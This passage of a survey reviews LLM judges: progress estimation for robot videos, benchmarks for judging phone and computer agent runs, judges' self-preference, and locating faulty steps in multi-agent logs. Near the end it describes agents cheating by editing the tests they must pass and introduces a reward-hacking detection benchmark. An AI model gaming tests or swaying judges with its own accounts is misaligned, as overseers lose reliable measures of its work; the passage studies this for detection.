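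The three general-purpose models at the bottom of the table also saw ordered frames, but they detected the reversal. Each estimate came from a separate request containing only the frames up to that moment, so the models had no earlier answers to extend. Their instructions also required them to lower the estimate if the robot undid completed work. *SOLE-R1* (2026) similarly includes a warning in its prompt for Gemini 3 Pro that progress can go down as well as up. Current models can therefore avoid the shortcut without shuffling, at least with separate requests and suitable instructions. Liu and colleagues did not test shuffled frames, so it is unknown whether shuffling would still help these models.

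Hu and colleagues did make that comparison, with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, and got mixed results. On the short two-object videos, GVL worked better with the frames in order. On household tasks whose videos averaged 390 frames, they used the estimates to select training data, keeping each ten-step stretch in which the estimated progress rose. With ordered frames, the model gave the same percentage at the beginning and end of 95 per cent of the stretches, so too little data remained and the robot trained on it never succeeded. With shuffled frames, the success rate was 34 per cent, still below the 44 per cent from training on all the data.

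The ordered series in this test was mostly flat rather than rising, but it too revealed little about what the robot was doing. The researchers also put every frame into a single request, whereas GVL had used 30 frames, so the test may have been too long for either version.

The right-hand columns of the table show a problem that better prompts have not solved. GPT-6.1 Sol gives the higher final score to the successful run in 90 per cent of comparisons between a success and a failure. Yet it identifies when errors occur barely better than random numbers do, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 do worse than random. When a robot tried and failed to fix an error, GPT-6.1 Sol's score correctly fell, rose and fell again in only 32 per cent of runs. Training a robot on these scores could reward it for repair attempts that don't fix the error.

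### Models trained to judge progress

Many recent systems train a model to estimate progress, and some of them shuffle the frames during training instead of in the prompt. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains a model to put shuffled frames in order, with the first frame fixed as in GVL, to prevent it from learning that later frames are always better. According to *Event2Reward* (2026), the reward model RynnValue is also trained on shuffled frames to discourage shortcuts. RoboMeter, the same model as Robometer in the two-object test, learns from videos that include rewound stretches, which probably explains its good Cycle-VOC.

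These defences don't give a model a memory. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the robot returns to positions that look alike after completing different amounts of work. For example, its empty gripper may hover over the table after placing the first object and again after the second. RoboMeter's rank correlation on such runs was 0.02 and RynnValue's was negative, compared with 0.90 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.91 for Flora. An estimate that simply rose with time would score 1 on this test, so a high score is informative only for models that also detect reversals, as GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora do.

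Flora, whose training included partly completed tasks and failed actions, ranked first overall among the models that had no example of the task, with 53 points to GPT-6.1 Sol's 48. Training on such data therefore still gives an advantage over the best general-purpose model, but not a large one.

The gain is much bigger for small models. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave models a demonstration labeled with progress percentages and one frame from the middle of a run. When the demonstration was in pictures, a 3-billion-parameter model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.33 with true progress. Training on 45,000 examples from other tasks raised this to 0.90, about the same as GPT-5's 0.89. When the demonstration was in words, the trained model scored 0.64 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. A single frame on its own was useless to GVL's model, but one frame can be enough when a model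 has a demonstration to compare it with.

The smaller untrained models seem to have been matching pictures. When Zhang and colleagues used a demonstration filmed from a different angle, one 32-billion-parameter model's correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.29, while GPT-5's stayed the same.

*ViVa* (2026) adapts a video generator, a model trained to produce the next frames of a video, to jointly predict the robot's coming movements and the value of its current state. The paper argues that estimating value depends on anticipating the future, which is close to the transfer hypothesis. It reports consistent gains on real robots, but the generator needed further training before it could estimate value, so the ability did not carry over from video prediction alone.

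### Using a demonstration to locate the robot

*VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) combines a trained judge with GVL's idea of learning from examples in the prompt. The judge takes the instruction, a complete demonstration in chronological order and the robot's current camera images, and estimates how far the robot has got. The system then searches ten demonstrations for the moment whose estimated progress is closest to the robot's, and gives the robot's policy what the demonstrator did next. Earlier systems chose the moment that looked most similar, which can come from the wrong stage of the task.

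The robot made ten attempts at each of eight tasks that were absent from the training data. It succeeded in 5 of the 80 attempts (6.2 per cent) without demonstrations, 12 (15.0 per cent) when it chose demonstrations by appearance and 19 (23.8 per cent) when it chose them by progress. These counts are small, so the advantage of choosing by progress over choosing by appearance is uncertain. On average, the robot completed 29 per cent of the steps without demonstrations, 42 per cent when it chose them by appearance and 56 per cent when it chose them by progress.

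The judge's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.52 with people's on the unfamiliar tasks, and 0.38 without the demonstration. Macesanu and colleagues also tested several methods that use frames from later in the run. GVL scored 0.29, and TOPReward had the highest score, 0.81, though the researchers note that its values rise with elapsed time whatever the robot does. Even when rank correlation is measured against human labels, a method can evidently score well by tracking elapsed time if the robot makes progress in most of the runs.

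Hu and colleagues' own method, the Agentic Reward System (ARS), has a model investigate the video rather than try to make a better single estimate. One agent lists the events in a run, zooming in on moments and parts of the picture as needed. A second agent, which doesn't see the first one's reasoning, checks each event against the frames before assigning any progress. On the long household tasks, robots trained on data that ARS selected succeeded 58 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for shuffled GVL with the same Qwen model. The figure was 52 per cent when a single agent did both jobs in one conversation.

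They also tested ARS on a real robot that had to fasten three screws on a washing machine. Trained on human demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 58 per cent of 200 trials. Adding all the recordings of robots attempting the task lowered the success rate to 50.5 per cent, but adding only the stretches that ARS judged to show good progress raised it to 72 per cent. When the judge's prompt also included three labelled pictures, two of correct fastening and one of a stalled screw, the success rate reached 81.5 per cent. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training. ARS is also slow and needs the whole video, so it is suitable for sorting recordings but not for guiding a robot as it works.

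## Judging whole runs of computer and phone agents

An agent that operates a phone or computer looks at the screen, taps or types, and looks again, so its run is a series of screenshots and actions. Judging a run usually means deciding whether the agent did what the user asked. A short program can sometimes check this by inspecting the device afterwards, but someone has to write a new program for each task. Developers therefore often use an LLM as the judge instead, both to rank agents and to supply the reward when they train one.

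### What the judge receives

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, designed a simple judge for phone agents. Its prompt contains the task, then the agent's actions in order and up to 48 reduced screenshots. The instructions are to judge the outcome rather than the route, to accept a task completed midway unless a later action undid it, and to assume nothing beyond the evidence. The judge answers 1 for success or 0 for failure, states its confidence, and gives a reason in one or two sentences.

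In one run, the task was to create a note in an app called Markor, with a given file name and the text "Ignorance is bliss". The screenshots show the right name and text in the editor, so a judge that compares the screen with the request answers 1. The correct answer is 0, because the agent never saved the note and the file doesn't exist. At least four of the five established judging methods in the study made this mistake. To avoid it, a judge would have to detect that no step saved the note, or be able to look for the file.

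Some judges receive more than this. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, give the judge a checklist for each task, with 8.4 items on average. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, write each subgoal as a "grading note", such as "Agent should enable Wifi". Their judge checks one note at a time, and they repeat each check and take the majority verdict. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, study agents that call software functions instead of tapping a screen. Their judge reads the conversation and the result of every call. A separate program compares the simulated device's data before and after the run to check for the changes the task should have produced.

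AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues published in 2025, was an early test of such judges. According to Wang and colleagues, it has 1,302 runs by web agents, which experts labelled for success, side effects and repetition, and compares 12 judges. Lù and colleagues gave most weight to precision because a developer who trains an agent on runs that a judge has approved needs those approvals to be right. Agent-RewardBench, by Men and colleagues, is a different benchmark that tests reward models on perception, planning and safety.

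### Thirty judges on 931 phone runs

Wang, Gu and colleagues did the same for phones in August 2026 with MobileJudgeBench. Four agents attempted 289 tasks from six existing benchmarks, which gave 931 runs in 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or a failure and discussed any disagreements. They labelled 53 per cent of the runs as successes, so a judge that always answered "success" would be right that often.

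The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 90.9 per cent. The table shows five of them, with Cohen's kappa calculated from the paper's figures. The last two columns give the agents' success rates according to the judge and according to the human labels.

| Judging method and model | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Kappa | Rank correlation | Average error in success rate (points) |
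|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9 | 87.6 | 96.3 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| AgentRewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 88.6 | 91.7 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 4.0 |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1 | 73.3 | 98.2 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 17.3 |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0 | 91.1 | 66.9 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 14.8 |
| A3 (last screen only), GPT-5-mini | 76.4 | 90.5 | 61.9 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 14.2 |

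The best judge agreed with the final labels 90.9 per cent of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.4 per cent before discussion. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one careful person on these runs. All five models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

The simple judge was significantly more accurate than the five established, more elaborate methods in 15 of 25 comparisons across five models, and none of those methods was significantly more accurate than the simple judge with any model. A 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to judge web agents scored 76.3 per cent, lower than all 30 judges, so its training did not carry over well to phones.

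To measure the effect on rankings, the researchers ranked 24 entries, each pairing an agent with a source benchmark. Judges' errors moved entries by as many as 13 places. Errors can change the order when they affect some agents more than others. Suppose three agents succeed on 80, 60 and 40 per cent of tasks. A judge that misses a quarter of every agent's successes reports 60, 45 and 30 per cent, which is too low but in the right order. If the judge instead misses half of the first agent's successes and none of the others', it reports 40, 60 and 40 per cent, and the best agent ties with the worst.

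The SPA-Bench and AndroidArena judges in the table have the same kappa but tend to make opposite errors. The SPA-Bench judge accepts almost every real success but also many failures, so it greatly overstates success rates, though it ranks the entries fairly well. The AndroidArena judge rejects a third of the real successes and ranks the entries much less well. Across all 30 judges, the quality of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with F1 and zero with precision. Each entry had only 19 to 67 runs, so even the human ranking is uncertain for entries with similar success rates.

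### Training agents on a judge's verdicts

Wang and colleagues also used verdicts as rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on the easier tasks in AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks, using GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The reward came from either AndroidWorld's own checking program or the simple judge with one of three models. They then used the checking program to test each agent on all 116 types of task. The table gives, in per cent, each reward source's accuracy, precision and recall on the AndroidWorld runs, and the success rate of the agent trained with it.

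| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Agent's success, best checkpoint | Agent's success, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6 | 98.6 | 87.2 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 86.9 | 93.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 75.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8 | 80.2 | 93.6 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

More accurate judges produced better agents, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The program had an advantage because it also defined the test, so the useful comparison is among the three LLM judges. Each success rate comes from 348 attempts, and the paper's reported computing time corresponds to one training run per source. With so few attempts, the gap of about four points between GPT-5-mini and the other two at the final checkpoint could be chance.

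GPT-5.2 and Qwen have the same accuracy, so comparing them might show which kind of error does more harm in training. False positives reward an agent for failing, and the researchers expected these to be worse. GPT-5.2 makes fewer of them, and training with it produced the better agent at the best checkpoint. But the two agents tied at the final checkpoint, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

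The program itself missed about one in eight of the runs that people judged successful. A hand-written check is reliable only for the outcomes its author foresaw.

### Judging each step

A verdict on the whole run doesn't show how the agent reached the outcome. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For every step in a run, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. They spent 5 to 20 hours on each task and produced more than 67,000 labels.

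An LLM judge then received each whole run in one request and answered the same four questions. Some requests contained hundreds of screenshots, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process them. The table compares two of these models, at their highest reasoning effort, with a second person who labelled the runs independently.

| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
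|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. Unlike the F1 in the KeyRoom test, this measure gives a low score to a judge that always answers "yes". People labelled 15.3 per cent of cases infeasible, so a judge that labelled every case feasible would score about 46, not far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 61.9.

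The judge does well on questions it can answer by comparing the screen with a written subgoal. Deciding whether a subgoal is feasible requires working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the task is to choose a menu option that isn't visible, the option may not exist, or it may be in a submenu the agent never opened. Identifying progress also requires an idea of what a good sequence of actions would be.

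The researchers suspect these two questions are more subjective. People agreed less on them, but the second person still scored above 90 on both, so subjectivity can explain only a small part of the gap. More reasoning made the judge too optimistic about feasibility. GPT-5.6 Sol called 9.7 per cent of cases infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1 per cent at the highest setting, which is further from the human figure.

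Despite these weaknesses, the judge's final verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal was right 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for the second person. Judging cost about 80 cents per task with Sol, or 5 cents with Luna, which was right 91.2 per cent of the time. Judging step by step also revealed waste that a verdict on the outcome would miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on actions that had nothing to do with the task. The next section covers the harder problem of finding the step that made a run fail.

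### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge with access to the phone could have opened the folder and found that the Markor note was missing. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such access helps, using 516 runs from 155 tasks. The agents had searched the web, reorganised files and databases, or edited office documents. For the files, databases and documents, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then explore with tools. For web searches, the judge could look things up itself.

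Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The largest gain was on PowerPoint tasks, where GPT-5-mini went from 45 to 76, and the smallest was on one set of database tasks, where it gained less than two points. Allowing more rounds of interaction helped on every type of task tested. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

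Part of the gain probably came from accepting runs that the judge had rejected for lack of proof. The PowerPoint set has two runs for each task. If one run in each pair succeeded, a judge that labeled every run a success would have an F1 of 67. On such a set, a judge that does better than guessing can score as low as 45 only if it misses more than half of the successes.

Access to the environment doesn't fully replace a stronger model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them, although the paper says its judges with tools consistently beat the best models without them. The researchers also chose tasks that suit this approach, leaving out those with unstable final states or with answers that change quickly, such as prices. For 27 of the search runs, the reference labels came from a vote among six LLMs, so a high score on those runs means agreement with other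 models rather than with people.

### Whether supplied criteria explain high agreement

Several recent benchmarks report high agreement between their judge and people. This may be because the judge receives explicit criteria and good evidence, so it only has to check a run against a standard instead of working one out.

The highest figure comes from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which gives phone agents incomplete requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent has to infer the restaurant from the user's history and ask about the time and the number of people. The judge's prompt includes a checklist, the user's profile and any details that the agent could have learned only by asking, so the judge doesn't have to infer or ask.

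The table compares four judges. The kappa for MobileJudgeBench is again calculated from the paper's figures.

| Benchmark | Judge | Supplied with the task and the run | Runs compared | Agreement with people (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | Checklist, user profile, hidden details | 100 | 97 | 0.94 |
| MobileJudgeBench | Gemini 3 Flash, simple judge | General guidelines | 931 | 91 | 0.82 |
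| iOSWorld | GPT-5.4 Mini | Checklist | 128 | 89 | 0.77 |
| MM-ToolSandBox | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Five general criteria | 100 | 86 | 0.71 |

The top row fits the explanation, but the next two don't. The simple judge had no checklist, yet it agreed with people slightly better than iOSWorld's judge, which had one. The choice of model doesn't explain this, because Gemini 3 Flash also judged the iOSWorld runs with the checklist and had a kappa of 0.79. However, many iOSWorld tasks involve several apps and up to 50 steps, so the checklist may have made up for the tasks being harder to judge.

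Judges seem to become less accurate when they write their own checklists. MobileJudgeBench includes a method from the A3 benchmark in which the LLM divides the task into essential states and checks each one. With all five models, this method was 3 to 13 points less accurate than the simple judge. With GPT-5-mini it had a precision of 92 per cent but a recall of only 64 per cent. By default a run must pass every item, so one wrong or misjudged item is enough to reject it. If a judge checks eight items and is right about each 97 per cent of the time, a perfect run passes all eight only 78 per cent of the time. Requiring only 80 per cent of the items raised the GPT-5-mini judge's accuracy from 78.1 to 81.2 per cent.

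The same arithmetic may explain why the MM-ToolSandBox judge is strict. A run has to meet all five criteria: completing the task, following instructions, using tools validly, causing no side effects and giving accurate information. The judge passed 34 of 100 runs, while a majority of human annotators passed 44. It wrongly passed 2 runs and wrongly failed 12. iPrefBench also requires a run to meet every criterion, but many of its runs really do fail at least one, and once the judge has failed a run on one criterion, an error on another doesn't change the verdict. This may be why its judge agreed with people on 97.0 per cent of whole runs but only 95.7 per cent of single criteria.

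Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, because the judge and the runs stay the same. The clearest is in OSWorld-Pro, where GPT-5.6 Sol came close to human performance when it had to check a written subgoal, but fell far behind when it had to decide for itself what counted as feasible or as progress. The iOSWorld results are weaker evidence of the same pattern. The judge made no errors on 27 checklist items about taps and selections, but was wrong on 15 per cent of the 166 items about whether the agent had reported something correctly. Its error rate on most other kinds of item was between 10 and 16 per cent, so most of the contrast comes from the 27 items on taps and selections.

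Explicit criteria therefore seem to help most when they include the right answer and the record shows whether the agent reached it. iPrefBench, for example, gives its judge the correct restaurant, time and number of people. An item such as "summarised the finances correctly" identifies what to check but doesn't define "correctly", so the judge has to decide what counts. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to give one judge the same runs with and without the checklist.

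High agreement is also limited as evidence, because the people who checked the iOSWorld and iPrefBench judges used the same checklists as the judges. If a checklist leaves out something that matters to the user, both the person and the judge will pass a run that should fail, and kappa will not reveal the mistake.

### Missing evidence and the length of a run

Many errors come from evidence that the judge didn't see or didn't use. In MobileJudgeBench, the simple judge was 2 to 7 points less accurate when it saw only the last screenshot than when it saw up to 48. In one run, the agent created a folder as asked and then moved to another screen, and judges that relied on the final screenshot marked the run as a failure. More screenshots didn't help when they were too small to read. GPT-5-mini was 86.7 per cent accurate with 192 tiny screenshots, compared with 90.3 per cent with 12 larger ones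 that had the same total number of pixels. Adding a list of the buttons and text on each screen made little difference.

Sometimes the screenshots don't show whether an agent succeeded. One agent, asked to add several songs to a play queue, added them through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result. Judges counted this success as a failure. The person labelling the run had to infer from the agent's actions that the songs were in the queue.

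Judging each screenshot separately causes the opposite error. Jang and colleagues tested a judge that examined one step at a time and ticked a checklist item as soon as any step seemed to satisfy it. This judge had up to 50 chances to tick each item, so even occasional mistakes added up. It wrongly ticked 188 items and had a kappa of 0.61 on whole runs, while the judge that read the whole run wrongly ticked 79 and had a kappa of 0.77.

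The length of a run can also indicate whether it succeeded. Failing agents tend to continue until they run out of steps. In iOSWorld, 51 per cent of the frontier models' failures used all 50 steps when the agents had full access to the labels on the screen. A judge could therefore do better than chance by treating long runs as failures, without understanding them. Shi and colleagues guarded against this in their desktop tasks by including long successes and short failures. The other benchmarks may reward the shortcut, as the ordered video frames did for robots, although these papers don't establish that judges use it.

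An agent's own account of its work can also sway a judge.

### Strict and lenient judges

How strict a judge is depends heavily on the model behind it. In MobileJudgeBench, Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five established judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, and 71 of them were failures that the judges had accepted. Qwen often overlooked a condition in the task. For example, when the user asked for the nearest car park, the judges accepted any car park. It also often accepted partly finished work.

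A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. On the 128 iOSWorld runs, the full GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.77 for GPT-5.4 Mini. By the paper's error counts, people judged 52 of the runs successful, GPT-5.4 Mini 50 and GPT-5.4 only 26, so using the larger model as the judge would have halved the agent's measured success rate.

A judge's reliability can also vary with the agent. The kappa of 0.77 comes from runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The same judge's kappa was 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. With so few runs, the margin of error is about 0.3 either way, so the difference may be partly chance, but the 0.77 may not hold for every agent.

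Developers can adjust strictness by combining judges and changing how many must pass a run. When GPT-5-mini applied all six methods in MobileJudgeBench, requiring at least three to pass a run gave 90 per cent precision and 93 per cent recall. Requiring five raised precision to 95 per cent but lowered recall to 67 per cent. Judges' reported confidence is of no use for adjusting strictness, because they described at least 95 per cent of their verdicts as high-confidence. The simple judge's verdicts also varied when the researchers applied it three times to the same 100 runs, changing on six runs with GPT-5-mini and on four with Gemini 3 Flash.

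### Preference for a model's own work

The studies of self-preference in the first section tested written answers. Researchers have since looked for the same bias in judgements of agents' runs and found little sign of it.

A judge may accept more failed runs from its own model's agent than from other agents partly because that agent's failures also fool other judges more often. In MobileJudgeBench, the simple judge with GPT-5-mini wrongly accepted 37.5 per cent of the GPT-5-mini agent's failed runs and 10.7 per cent of other agents' failures, a gap of about 27 points. Judges based on other models were also fooled more often by this agent, with an average gap of about 16 points, which leaves an excess of 11 points for GPT-5-mini. This estimate comes from 56 failed runs, with a margin of error from about 1 to 21 points. Averaged over all six methods, GPT-5-mini showed no clear bias, and Qwen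 was harsher on its own family's failures than on others'.

Other researchers checked whether their judge favoured agents from its own company by adding a judge from a different one. On iOSWorld, a Gemini judge passed OpenAI's agents slightly more often than the OpenAI judge did. Ma and colleagues had two other models rescore the MM-ToolSandBox runs. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, and they found no evidence that their Claude judge favoured Claude agents. Ning and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the simulated user and one of the agents tested, but they report consistent results with a Gemini judge.

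The argument in OSWorld-Pro is less convincing. Wang and colleagues found it reassuring that their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked four Claude models above itself by the share of tasks fully completed. But a judge biased in its own favor could produce the same ranking if the Claude models were further ahead than its scores suggest. When the same judge measured the share of feasible subgoals completed, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places. Without human labels for the same runs, neither ranking can establish whether the judge is biased.

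All of these checks used phone and computer tasks, most of which have a fairly definite outcome, such as booking the right table. A model judging a research report has to decide what counts as good work, so a preference for its own output might affect that verdict more.

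## Finding the faulty step in a run, and the cheating run among many

A developer who knows that a run failed still has to find the step that caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. A run can also pass because the agent cheated, for example by editing the test it was supposed to pass. In both cases the judge looks for the element that doesn't fit, so these tasks are closer to the sequence tasks in the early sections than pass-or-fail verdicts are.

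### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied teams of LLM agents that take turns, such as a planner, a web browser and a programmer. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Let τ be the original run, and let τₜ be the run after someone corrects step t, leaves the earlier steps alone and makes the later ones correct too. Step t is a decisive error if

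Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Suppose a team of agents has to work out the price of two museum tickets. At step 2 the browsing agent opens last year's price list, and at step 5 the programming agent adds the booking fee twice. Correcting step 5 would leave last year's price in the total, but correcting step 2 and doing the rest properly would give the right answer. Step 2 is therefore the decisive error, and the browsing agent is responsible.

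If the definition is taken literally, a harmless step can count as the faulty one. Suppose that at step 1 the planner misspelt the museum's name and the search engine corrected the spelling. The misspelling had no effect, but fixing it and everything after it would also turn the failure into a success. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a later study, has the same problem because it also lets the rest of the run "unfold correctly" after the correction. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to use judgement to choose the most serious mistake.

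Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams. A program assembled 126 of the teams, and their logs have at most 10 steps. People designed the other team, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them.

The labels are estimates, because the experts inferred from the logs what a correction would have changed. Restarting a run from the corrected step, as researchers did with failed ARC-AGI-3 games, would test that inference.

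### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log and named the agent and step responsible for the failure. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake. In the third, it picked the half of the log that it judged to contain the decisive error, and kept halving until one step remained. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over prompts with and without the correct answer to the team's task.

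| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Halving | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| Random guessing | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent at fault but worst for identifying the faulty step. Going step by step was slightly better than halving the log for finding the step. On the short logs, neither of these two methods found the step much more often than guessing would, and all three did worse than guessing when the prompt left out the correct answer.

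A judge can often name the agent responsible for a failure without finding the error. If a team fails to answer a question about a website, the browsing agent is an obvious guess. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures, but a judge that blamed that agent every time would have reached the same conclusion.

The methods fail to identify the faulty step for different reasons. A judge that checks the steps in order stops at its first false alarm, so if it wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound steps, it has only a 38 per cent chance of reaching a decisive error at step 20. Repeatedly halving a log of 64 steps until one is left takes six decisions, and a judge that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time will get all six right 26 per cent of the time. A judge that reads the whole log at once avoids both problems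 but has to pick out one detail from a long text.

On the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method picked a step within five steps of the error 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the step-by-step method. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and all three methods were close to zero at 93 steps or more.

Combining methods helped GPT-4o find the decisive step. It found the step in 12.3 per cent of the Magentic-One logs when it first named an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps. This took almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

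A second benchmark from the same year tested whether models could find every error in a log, decisive or not. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 logs with 841 labelled errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a localisation accuracy of 55 per cent on web research and 24 per cent on programming. When it also had to name the type of error, its scores fell to 18 and 5 per cent. The programming logs were too long for three of the eight models to process.

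### Results in 2026

Newer models are much better at this. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on part of Who&When and got these results, in per cent.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
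| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages correspond to about 63 short logs and 28 from Magentic-One, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column is a single log. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance. On the longer logs, the leading models named the faulty step 25 to 39 per cent of the time and the small open models 0 to 11 per cent, so the paper understates the gap when it describes the leading models as only modestly better.

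Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the small models' internal activity contains information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from that activity. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right on 48 per cent of the short logs and 29 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. The same model's written answers, with the best prompt, were right on only 14 and 7 per cent. The researchers then strengthened the connection between attention heads that focus on the faulty step and heads that determine the written answer, which raised the model's own scores to 30 and 11 per cent.

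They conclude that the models encode the answer but don't output it. This would fit the earlier rock-paper-scissors and hidden-state experiments, which suggested that a model can follow a pattern without being able to state it. However, the probe, unlike the prompted model, had learned from labelled failures, so some of its advantage may come from regularities such as where in a log mistakes usually occur. The researchers also used labelled failures to choose the attention heads, so the same doubt applies to their second result.

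Specialised methods have made progress too. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a lightweight system that generates no text and takes a step's position into account, and reports that it identifies the faulty step in Who&When more accurately than LLM-based methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method named the faulty step more accurately than the others it tested, but that all of them were much better at naming the agent at fault.

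The faulty step remains hard to find in longer runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in runs of programming, terminal and science tasks. These annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a first mistake isn't necessarily decisive, and agents still solved the task after about 30 per cent of these mistakes. The best of six judges located the first mistake in 26.8 per cent of the failed programming runs and 32.3 per cent of the failed terminal runs. On the science runs, which averaged only 10 steps, the best score was 63.2 per cent.

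These scores combine two kinds of error, since a judge can miss the failure or place it at the wrong step. Claude Opus 4.6 located the first mistake in 7 per cent of the failed programming runs and reported no mistake in 68 per cent. When it did report a mistake, it chose the right step about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Rahman and colleagues say that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The best F1 scores for detection were 69.9 on programming and 88.2 on terminal tasks. But failed runs are so common in the test set that a judge that flagged every run would score 67.5 and 85.7. Detection was clearly better than this baseline only on the science runs, where the best judge scored 80.0 and flagging every run would score 54.3.

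Their labels help explain why the first mistake is hard to find. In programming runs, a step was wrong 3 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40 per cent after a wrong one. A judge therefore tends to find a cluster of errors and has to work out where it began. About 43 per cent of failed runs had no single turning point, so there is no good answer for a judge to find in those runs.

Checking a run in smaller pieces may work better than reading it all at once. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that a system that examined the support for each of an agent's claims located errors better than a model that was simply given the whole run.

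### One run or several

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way it is measured instead of doing the task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 programming runs, 268 with reward hacking and 249 without, to test whether judges can detect it.

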